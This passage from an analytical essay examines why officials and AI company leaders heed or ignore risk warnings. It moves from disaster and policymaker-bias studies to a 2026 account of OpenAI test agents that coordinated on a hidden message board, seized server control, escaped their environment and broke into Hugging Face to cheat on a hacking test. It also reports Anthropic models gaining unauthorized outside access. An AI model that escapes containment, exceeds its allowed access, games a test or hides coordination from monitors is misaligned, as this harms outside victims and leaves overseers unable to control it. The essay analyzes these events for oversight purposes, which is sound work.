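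The government could have required TEPCO to act, but politicians often get little credit for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. A president who fully understood the risks would therefore still have an electoral reason to favor relief over preparedness.

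Governments don't hand out disaster money at random, so the study can't rule out other differences between counties that received it and counties that didn't. Voters may also be less foolish than the result suggests, because families know when they have received a relief payment but can't easily tell a useful levee from a wasteful one in a year without a flood. Officials who spend money on AI safety have the same difficulty, because a catastrophe that never happens looks the same whether they prevented it or it was never going to occur. Human extinction would also leave no voters to reward officials for relief, so the prospect of that reward gives officials no reason to take the risk seriously.

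### What warnings about AI lack

Disaster researchers mostly agree on what makes a warning effective. According to WUSF's *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (2025), people are more likely to evacuate when a forecast is clear, specific to their area and direct about the expected impact. Mileti and Sorensen say warnings should also be consistent and frequent, and tell people exactly what to do and by when. The table compares a good hurricane warning with two kinds of AI warning.

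| Feature | Good hurricane warning | The 2023 statement on extinction | A bad test result for one AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Gives the expected depth of water | Names extinction but not how it would happen | Describes a behavior, such as deceiving testers; the eventual harm is unclear |
| Local | Covers a particular evacuation zone | Covers all of humanity | Concerns one model at one company |
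| Repeated | Forecasters update it several times a day | Others often repeat the message, but experts contradict each other | Often appears once, when the company releases the model |
| Tied to a named action | "Leave by 6 p.m." | Asks for priority and assigns no task | Only if the company has a pre-set threshold |

AI test results come closer to a useful warning than general statements do, but their most obvious gap is that they lack instructions on what to do. Even official evacuation notices can be unclear about this. Among people who knew of a notice for their community before Hurricane Earl, 16 percent weren't sure whether officials had ordered them to leave or only recommended it. An executive who reads that a model showed "concerning" behavior has even less guidance.

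Confirming a warning is also harder for AI executives than for residents, who can look at the sky or check an official forecast. An executive who checks what rival companies are doing will find them carrying on as usual, perhaps because they are looking to her for the same signal.

Better wording has a limited effect even in hurricane warnings. As Hurricane Ike approached Texas in 2008, forecasters warned that people who stayed in some low-lying areas faced "certain death" from the storm surge. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* cites a study that found the warning had relatively little effect on how concerned people were about the surge.

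## Experiments and surveys with officials, managers and AI developers

Politicians, civil servants and AI developers weigh evidence for a living, unlike most people in the hurricane surveys and laboratory experiments. This experience might make them handle unwelcome information more carefully, but they might also handle it worse, because they tend to have stronger opinions and more practice at defending them.

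### Reading figures that favor the other side

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councilors in Denmark, and 954 took part in a set of experiments. Danish councils decide whether to provide services themselves or hire private companies, and councilors disagree about which works better. The participants stated their views on this, then saw made-up figures on two schools and had to say which performed better. The figures took some care to read. For example, a school with 105 satisfied parents and 20 dissatisfied ones does better than a school with 225 satisfied and 75 dissatisfied, because 84 percent of parents are satisfied at the first and 75 percent at the second.

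About three-quarters of councilors answered correctly, whatever their politics, when the researchers called the schools A and B. Their accuracy depended heavily on their politics when the researchers called one school public and the other private. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, councilors whose views best matched the figures were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 percent for those whose views clashed most with the figures.

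In another experiment, councilors saw one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation centers, all pointing to the same answer. When the private center did better, the gap in correct answers between its supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased. This was mostly because councilors who liked the answer got it right more often, while those who disliked it did about as badly as before. The gap also grew when the public center did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens gave broadly similar results, so experience in office seems to have made little difference.

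Some councilors may have relied on what they knew about real schools, which would be reasonable outside an experiment. But the researchers had told them to judge only from the figures, and prior knowledge doesn't easily explain why politics mattered more when there were more figures. Christensen and Moynihan, who study how policymakers use evidence, point out that politicians not only misread information that doesn't support the conclusion they want but also play down its importance.

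Civil servants have an official duty to be impartial, but they too misread figures more often when the figures concerned a contested policy. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Some saw figures on whether a skin cream cured rashes, and others saw the same figures presented as the effect of minimum wages on the poor. Sixty-five percent of those shown the skin-cream figures interpreted them correctly, compared with 45 percent of those shown the minimum-wage figures.

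When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, staff who most strongly favored equal incomes were about 6 points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer correctly. When the figures showed that it helped them, staff who most strongly favored unequal incomes were about 7 points less likely to answer correctly. These differences are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics, so ideology probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The minimum-wage question may also have been harder, because it described what happened after some places changed their laws, not the results of an experiment.

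The same staff were sensitive to wording. They chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Twenty-two percent preferred the gamble when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, and 65 percent did when it described them as deaths.

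Officials' past decisions can influence their judgment as much as ideology can. In a 2018 study, Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The legislators were more inclined than nonpoliticians to stick with a project because of what they had already spent on it, and to favor a policy when it was presented as the status quo. A minister who has spent years promoting an AI industry might be reluctant to change course for the same reason, even with no ideological stake in AI.

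Discussion may reduce some of these errors. When 81 British development economists answered Banuri and colleagues' questions alone and then in pairs, accuracy on the minimum-wage question rose by 12 percent. They had seen the question that morning, so practice could explain the improvement. According to a World Bank brief on this follow-up, discussion eliminated the bias toward continuing projects because of past spending, but didn't reduce the effect of describing deaths instead of lives saved. The researchers think discussion helps most when there is a right answer that one person can show to another. There may be such an answer to whether an AI model passed a particular test, but probably not to how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

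### Too much weight on good news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 policymakers, development-agency staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment, saw hypothetical results from two studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result:

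new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = V_old / (V_old + V_study).

Each V is a variance, which measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study reports a gain of 4. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and she should raise her estimate to 3. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 9, k is 0.1 and she should raise it only to 2.2.

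Participants departed from this rule by moving further toward results that were better than they expected than toward results that were worse, and by distinguishing too little between precise and imprecise studies. Vivalt and Coville calculated that these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 percent too large. The range in which participants were 95 percent sure the effect lay was also 31 percent too narrow. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, but the policymakers started out more hopeful and more certain, despite knowing less about the programs.

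People paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. It might therefore be better to report that an AI model deceived its testers in 12 of 40 trials than to give a percentage with a margin of error.

### The Brazilian mayors

An experiment in Brazil gives a more favorable picture of politicians. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials could keep the tickets or give some up to learn what a study had found about early-childhood programs. Ninety-nine percent were willing to give up at least one, and the average was about 45 tickets, worth roughly $36.

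The officials also used what they learned. On average, their new estimates gave about one-third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to their earlier beliefs. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored good news or results that confirmed their beliefs. However, 28 percent of officials didn't change their estimates at all, which suggests that people can want information and still not use it. Some of these officials may have made small changes that the survey missed because it accepted only rounded answers.

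In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a conference to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which studies had found to be effective. Thirty-eight percent of those invited attended. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, about 32 percent of those whose mayors had not been invited were using the letters. The researchers estimated that attending raised a municipality's chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

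This is a large effect for such a short session, but it implies that about nine in ten of the mayors who attended would have had the same policy anyway. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. And the mayors may have responded to the idea of sending letters, or to an implied recommendation, rather than to the research.

Hjort and colleagues note that the letters were cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The letters also brought in money, and a mayor could adopt them without admitting an earlier mistake. The Danish councilors and the development staff were asked to interpret a table that supported the other side of an argument they cared about. Many got it wrong, even though answering correctly didn't require them to spend money or change a policy. At Fukushima, accepting the tsunami estimate would have been both expensive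 and embarrassing.

These cases suggest that officials use evidence well when it doesn't threaten their beliefs or past decisions and is easy to act on. This is plausible but not proven, since no experiment varied both conditions and the experiments differed in country, subject and task. The pattern also has exceptions. The Danish bias appeared even on road maintenance, which is not an especially emotional political issue, and Vivalt and Coville found a preference for good news about the same general kind of program that Hjort and colleagues studied.

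If the pattern holds for AI, an executive should readily accept evidence that a cheap filter stops a model from helping to make weapons. She should find it much harder to accept evidence that her company's plan for controlling its next model won't work, because she may have promised investors that the plan will work, and the remedy could be a long delay.

### What developers and experts say about AI risk

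The developers in *The Perils of Agency* behaved much as this account would predict. All 35 worked at IBM and had experience dealing with risks in AI agents. In interviews, they ranked five risks to their own products and explained the order. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent do its job badly, 13 to risks that would put users off and 11 to risks of breaking the law. One developer postponed addressing the risk that users would trust the agent too much because it was "much longer along the road map."

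Twenty-two developers said safeguards added to engineering costs, and 12 said safeguards could make the agent less useful, for example by restricting the tools it could use. Fifteen described some risks as another team's responsibility. All of this can happen without anyone avoiding information, because a developer can understand a risk and still spend the week on a feature that a customer has asked for.

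Some developers gave a risk higher priority when they didn't know how to fix it. For instance, one moved leaks of confidential data up the list because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. This runs against avoidance, since people who avoid frightening problems would be expected to give them lower priority. But a data leak is much less frightening than a catastrophe, and these developers were describing their priorities to an interviewer who also worked at IBM.

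In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The figure was 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, five risks remained above 10 percent.

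These numbers are not comparable with estimates of p(doom), because either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators most responsible for dealing with the risks, and AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues argue that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act. In the hidden-information game, the person who chooses whether to look is also not the one who loses money. The comparison is weakest for human extinction, which would kill the developers too.

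The reasons informed people give for disagreeing about the danger might show whether their disagreement is honest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

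This fits honest disagreement, but it doesn't rule out motivated discounting. Forecasts are ambiguous, and in the experiments with electric shocks, ambiguity made wishful thinking worse. Someone who wanted to be reassured would find it easier to adopt an optimistic forecast than to deny a test result. Koçak and colleagues also note that they studied the reasons people gave in public, which may differ from people's actual reasons for their opinions.

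### An experiment with AI leaders

None of these three studies let leaders of AI companies choose freely whether to learn about catastrophic risk, so none can measure how often such leaders avoid the information. An experiment could measure this by adapting the methods used in Brazil and in the hidden-information game.

Independent evaluators would prepare several two-minute briefings on real safety findings that the participants had not yet seen. Participants would first estimate the risk and say what they would do about it. They could then read the briefing or decline it in private, with no penalty for either choice. All participants would agree beforehand that a few of them, chosen at random, would get the briefing whatever they chose. The researchers could then see whether the information changed the minds of people who had declined it. If it didn't, those people may have been discounting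 the finding, or may have had good reasons to think it unimportant.

The researchers would vary the offer at random:

| What changes | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing covers a catastrophic risk or a neutral technical subject | People decline both equally often | Lack of time or interest, not avoidance |
| It concerns the participant's own company or a rival | People decline more often when it concerns their own | They are protecting a commitment or their self-image |
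| It comes before or after a decision to release a model | People are more willing to read it afterwards | They wanted to keep an excuse or their resolve |
| It comes with a cheap remedy or with none | People are more willing to read it when there is a remedy | Dread, or fear of having to take costly action |
| Participants say what they would do if rivals had to act too, or if they did not | They read it either way but act only if rivals must | The race incentive |

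Recruiting enough participants would be a serious problem. If 20 percent of people declined one version of the briefing and 40 percent declined another, the researchers would need about 80 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 390 per group to detect a difference like the one in the experiment with unpleasant screams, 24 versus 33 percent. Because there are too few chief executives of frontier AI companies, the researchers could include board members, senior scientists, large investors and officials, and offer each person several briefings, but they would then learn less about the few people with the most power.

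Leaders who avoid bad news might also avoid the experiment. Researchers could offer the briefings at an industry conference that these leaders already attend, as Hjort and colleagues did with the mayors, and count who comes. Company lawyers worried about liability might advise executives not to read the briefings. The researchers could test for this by telling some participants that nobody would keep a record of who had read the briefing, if they could honestly promise it. They should also check a year later whether the companies had changed anything, because an executive may read a two-minute briefing out of politeness.

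## What the record of AI companies shows

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the best evidence about AI leaders is what their companies have done. That evidence improved a lot in 2026, when OpenAI published a dated account of an accident and of the warnings it had missed, and Anthropic explained in writing why it was withdrawing a promise to pause. Outsiders can now roughly compare what each company knew with what it did next.

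### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had some reason to expect trouble of this kind. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, already treated hacking ability as a serious danger. On May 19, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published an assessment of the agents used inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which had given it access. According to the newsletter *The Arena* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start small "rogue deployments" within the companies. A week later, some of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a system that was meant to keep them offline.

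OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes four occasions when people or software at the company noticed something wrong:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still didn't know about the message board |
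| June 27 | A security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After a server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
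| July 19 | A monitor flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, after the tests had resumed. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

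OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI released the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

The term "information avoidance" poorly describes most of this record. OpenAI ran the test to find out how dangerous its models were, its staff investigated the alerts, and the record contains no case of anyone turning down a free report.

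The closest thing to avoidance is a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and that the new system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The definition of avoidance requires that information be free, and this information was not. Still, even without hindsight, it seems odd not to have monitored a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

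Normalcy bias better explains the decision on June 27. A hacking test had produced something that looked like hacking, and the responders correctly traced it to the test, which may have reassured them. On July 5 they found something worse, but they could still treat it as a broken server with known holes. They fixed those holes, and the agents found others the day after the tests resumed.

There is also good evidence of a plain failure to pass information on. A team in May and the responders in June had each seen the message board, yet the leaders in charge in July did not know it existed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the case this way. OpenAI says the agents' behavior did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer who finds agents leaving each other notes will ask which vulnerability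 to close, and that was easier to answer in a day than why the agents were cooperating at all, which is what a researcher who studies whether models behave as intended will want to know.

Normalcy bias and poor communication together explain the sequence fairly well, but nobody has published what the on-call staff were thinking. A fair judgment of them would also require knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless. Their leaders' ignorance is harder to classify. Executives decide which events their staff must report to them, so they can stay uninformed for years without refusing to read anything. That would be strategic ignorance if they wanted to stay uninformed, but there is no sign that OpenAI's leaders did.

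OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. In a hypothetical case where stopping a test for a day costs $1 million and a break-in would cost $200 million, stopping is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing a break-in. Without the rule, an engineer on call at night may give more weight to the $1 million and the annoyed colleagues than to that small chance.

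### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, the day after discovering it. At a security conference in early August, it described the agents' behavior, and on August 26 it published its 37-page technical report. It also invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and they published their own findings the same day.

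Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, extended to six after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

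Wijk and colleagues learned a great deal about the agents, but their scope excluded the training incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation. The only detailed account of how people at the company handled the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

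Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers but object that the company chose the investigators and what they saw. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents, and they had so much material that they relied on another OpenAI model to analyze much of it. Jackson and Ford acknowledge that there may be legitimate reasons for the limits. A company that wanted to avoid the truth is unlikely to have handed over more than a thousand transcripts, but one that wanted to learn about its agents while protecting its managers might have chosen similar terms.

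OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as does Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. The near-miss experiments suggest that this kind of description encourages precautions. OpenAI also mentioned that its customers lost no data and that its deployed products have stronger safeguards, but it didn't make either point the main lesson.

### The first pause

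OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Days after the disclosure, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached that level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this followed from "a plain reading" of the policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

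On August 7, OpenAI decided that a different model, the unreleased Astra, might be at the Critical level. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its announcement named the attack as one of two reasons for urgency.

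The pre-set threshold partly worked. A test result that OpenAI had named in advance led it to delay valuable work without waiting for rivals, which is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. But two weeks is a short time, and by September 1 OpenAI was planning to limit access to Astra's advanced hacking features rather than withhold the model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). It was also rewriting the framework that had required the pause. The new version may be stricter, because OpenAI wants it to cover more of the training process, but the company was changing the rule just as the rule had begun to delay its work.

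Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes two sympathetic outsiders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought the effort was legitimate but expected its length to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to check whether a model behaves as intended.

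OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff, by contrast, suggests information avoidance. The company has broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, this is the third safety group it has dismantled. A reorganization can spread expertise to where people need it, but it can also leave nobody whose main job is to tell the chief executive bad news.

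### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic's leaders had been unusually open about the danger. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reports that four of them signed the 2023 extinction statement. In September 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

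On February 24, 2026, it removed this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
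- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act.
- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to the second list on its own. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing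 ahead".

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can commit to treating an unclear test result as a dangerous one, even if that result would be unlikely to convince other people. Anthropic says it did this when it added safeguards because it could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It could have applied the same rule to pausing.

The argument about competition is better. If Anthropic believes that stopping alone would make a catastrophe more likely, keeping the promise would be wrong by its own standards. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen". It also says it knew in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements by itself, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. A promise to pause unless it could meet a nearly impossible requirement is close to a promise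 to pause, and Anthropic withdrew it before that requirement took effect.

Like the residents interviewed before Hurricane Sandy, Anthropic became less willing to keep its promise as the time to act approached, but it changed the promise publicly and explained why. It also points out that it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

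Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some no longer saw any value in AI companies' safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, giving every company more reason to loosen its commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, already had a low opinion of the original policy. She argued that it concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

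Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August 2026 report included embarrassing lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. A company avoiding information about its own failures would not collect them like this. But the old policy specified what Anthropic would do about a sufficiently bad finding, while the reporting requirement mainly obliges it to explain itself.

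### Amodei's call to slow down

On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. About a month after Anthropic's statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the whole industry should slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wrote that every frontier AI company should act as though the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had some reason to do so, because its own models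 had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

The August and September positions are technically compatible, because Amodei's "pacing" does not mean halting training, but the change of emphasis is striking. It may have been an ordinary response to evidence, since the investigators' report, which Amodei cites, came out between the two statements and revealed much more about how the agents had cooperated. Two other events may also have contributed: OpenAI had just slowed down, which made it less risky for Anthropic to call for the same thing, and a former researcher had publicly accused both companies of recklessness days before the essay appeared.

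In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators but left limits on the speed of development to agreements with others. The evaluators had started work by November, according to his second essay, in which he also proposed legislation and described other voluntary steps. Lotz reported that Anthropic also delayed its next training run that month. The delay went beyond what Amodei had promised in September, and it is better evidence of sincerity than either essay because the company lost time by it.

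Amodei also makes a new promise in the second essay. He writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old policy tied a pause to test results and safeguards, whereas this promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. If they were discounting bad news, they would never reach the belief that is supposed to make them stop. Anthropic could fairly reply that its old thresholds also required judgment, which is why it found them so hard to apply. Even so, an outside evaluator can dispute a test result more easily than a claim about what a chief executive believes.

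In a November 18 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, the signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported. They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the withdrawn commitment to pause.

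The contradiction is real, but Amodei answers it in his second essay with a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that these rivals then become much more interested in those practices. The strategy works best for the leading company. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing these two effects.

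Some of the record supports him. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But if rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy its retreats, a fear expressed in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The strategy also gives Anthropic a lasting reason to stay near the front of AI development, however dangerous that becomes. The argument depends on how much the total risk would fall if Anthropic withdrew, and critics could examine it much better if the company published its own estimate.

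In a September interview, Altman also supported pacing and accepted that AI could escape human control. According to Umoh, he suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. He had written in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. By then OpenAI had taken a costly step alone, but Altman, like Amodei, looked to cooperation for larger ones.

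### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

A company can evidently test its models and admit to problems even if its leaders have not publicly raised the alarm. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but the company gave METR access to its internal agents in early 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it also disclosed that its own models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth.

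xAI went in the opposite direction. Its founder, Elon Musk, had called for a moratorium on training powerful models in 2023, but the same index dropped the company from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. This looks like a gap between words and conduct, which calculated talk would explain, but so would an attempt to catch up with richer rivals. A poor grade could also partly reflect how little a company publishes. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grading penalized companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls.

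The index's ranking for assessing risks also doesn't show how quickly a company acts on what its tests reveal. In July OpenAI ranked first in that category because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board since May, and some of its staff knew. The ranking may still have been accurate as a measure of testing.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said much the same about competition as Amodei. According to Semafor, both suggested early in 2026 that no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's pause that August is a small counterexample, but only a much longer pause would show that they were wrong.

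### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Several people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Jan Leike, who ran an earlier OpenAI safety team, left in 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products".

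Resignation is better evidence of belief than a signature on a statement, because people who resign usually give up money and influence. Coxon's complaint also supports the race explanation, since he accused the companies of putting competition first, not of failing to understand the risk. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and a list of departures doesn't show how many had to do with safety. Umoh adds that the longer someone has worked on a technology they later denounce, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or trying to clear their name.

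Departures might also change the companies. Freedman argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause, so the threat of departures may push leaders to act. But once worried employees leave, they can no longer object in internal meetings. Simulations by Sonderegger and colleagues suggest that a small change in a group's members can lead the whole group to avoid information, but nobody knows whether any AI company is near such a point.

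### Comparing the record with the predictions

The first section's table asked four questions of each explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have left enough evidence for a rough set of answers:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pay for tests or refuse them? | Pays, but did not monitor these tests fully and limited what outside investigators could examine | Pays, publishes some of its own lapses and has admitted embedded evaluators |
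| Does private conduct match public words? | Partly; it paused as its policy required, but broke up its preparedness team | Partly; it delayed a training run, but had withdrawn its promise to pause |
| Does conduct change when rivals must stop too? | Unknown; Altman favors collective action | Unknown; its policy contains commitments that apply only if rivals do the same |
| Does it change when information arrives unasked? | Not enough in May and June; a great deal after July 20 | Yes, after a rival's accident |

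Neither company behaves like someone who refuses a free test. Both spend heavily to find out what their models can do, and both have published results that made them look bad. If avoidance matters at these companies, it probably concerns narrower subjects, such as how managers handled an early warning, and the public evidence on those is limited.

The race incentive best fits what both chief executives say. Anthropic's conditional commitments are what one would expect from a company that would slow down if its rivals did, but such commitments are easy to make while no agreement exists to trigger them. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay both held up valuable work, which is harder to explain if the companies' talk is calculated. Still, outsiders cannot rule out that the companies wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public.

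Motivated discounting could still affect what a company decides to do about a result. In the table of predictions, a person who discounts a warning pays for a test and then disputes a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly accepted the results but doubted whether they called for stopping. On June 27, OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing and judged that the test could go on. Anthropic could not rule out that its models were dangerous, and judged that pausing alone would do no good. Such judgments depend on guesses about what would happen otherwise, which are even more ambiguous than test results and so leave more room for wishful thinking.

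This suggests that outsiders would learn more from the minutes of a meeting about whether to resume a test than from further test results. It doesn't show that either company was discounting anything. The on-call staff had no obvious stake in continuing the test, and people with nothing to gain from AI have also argued that pausing alone would achieve little.

### What outsiders don't see

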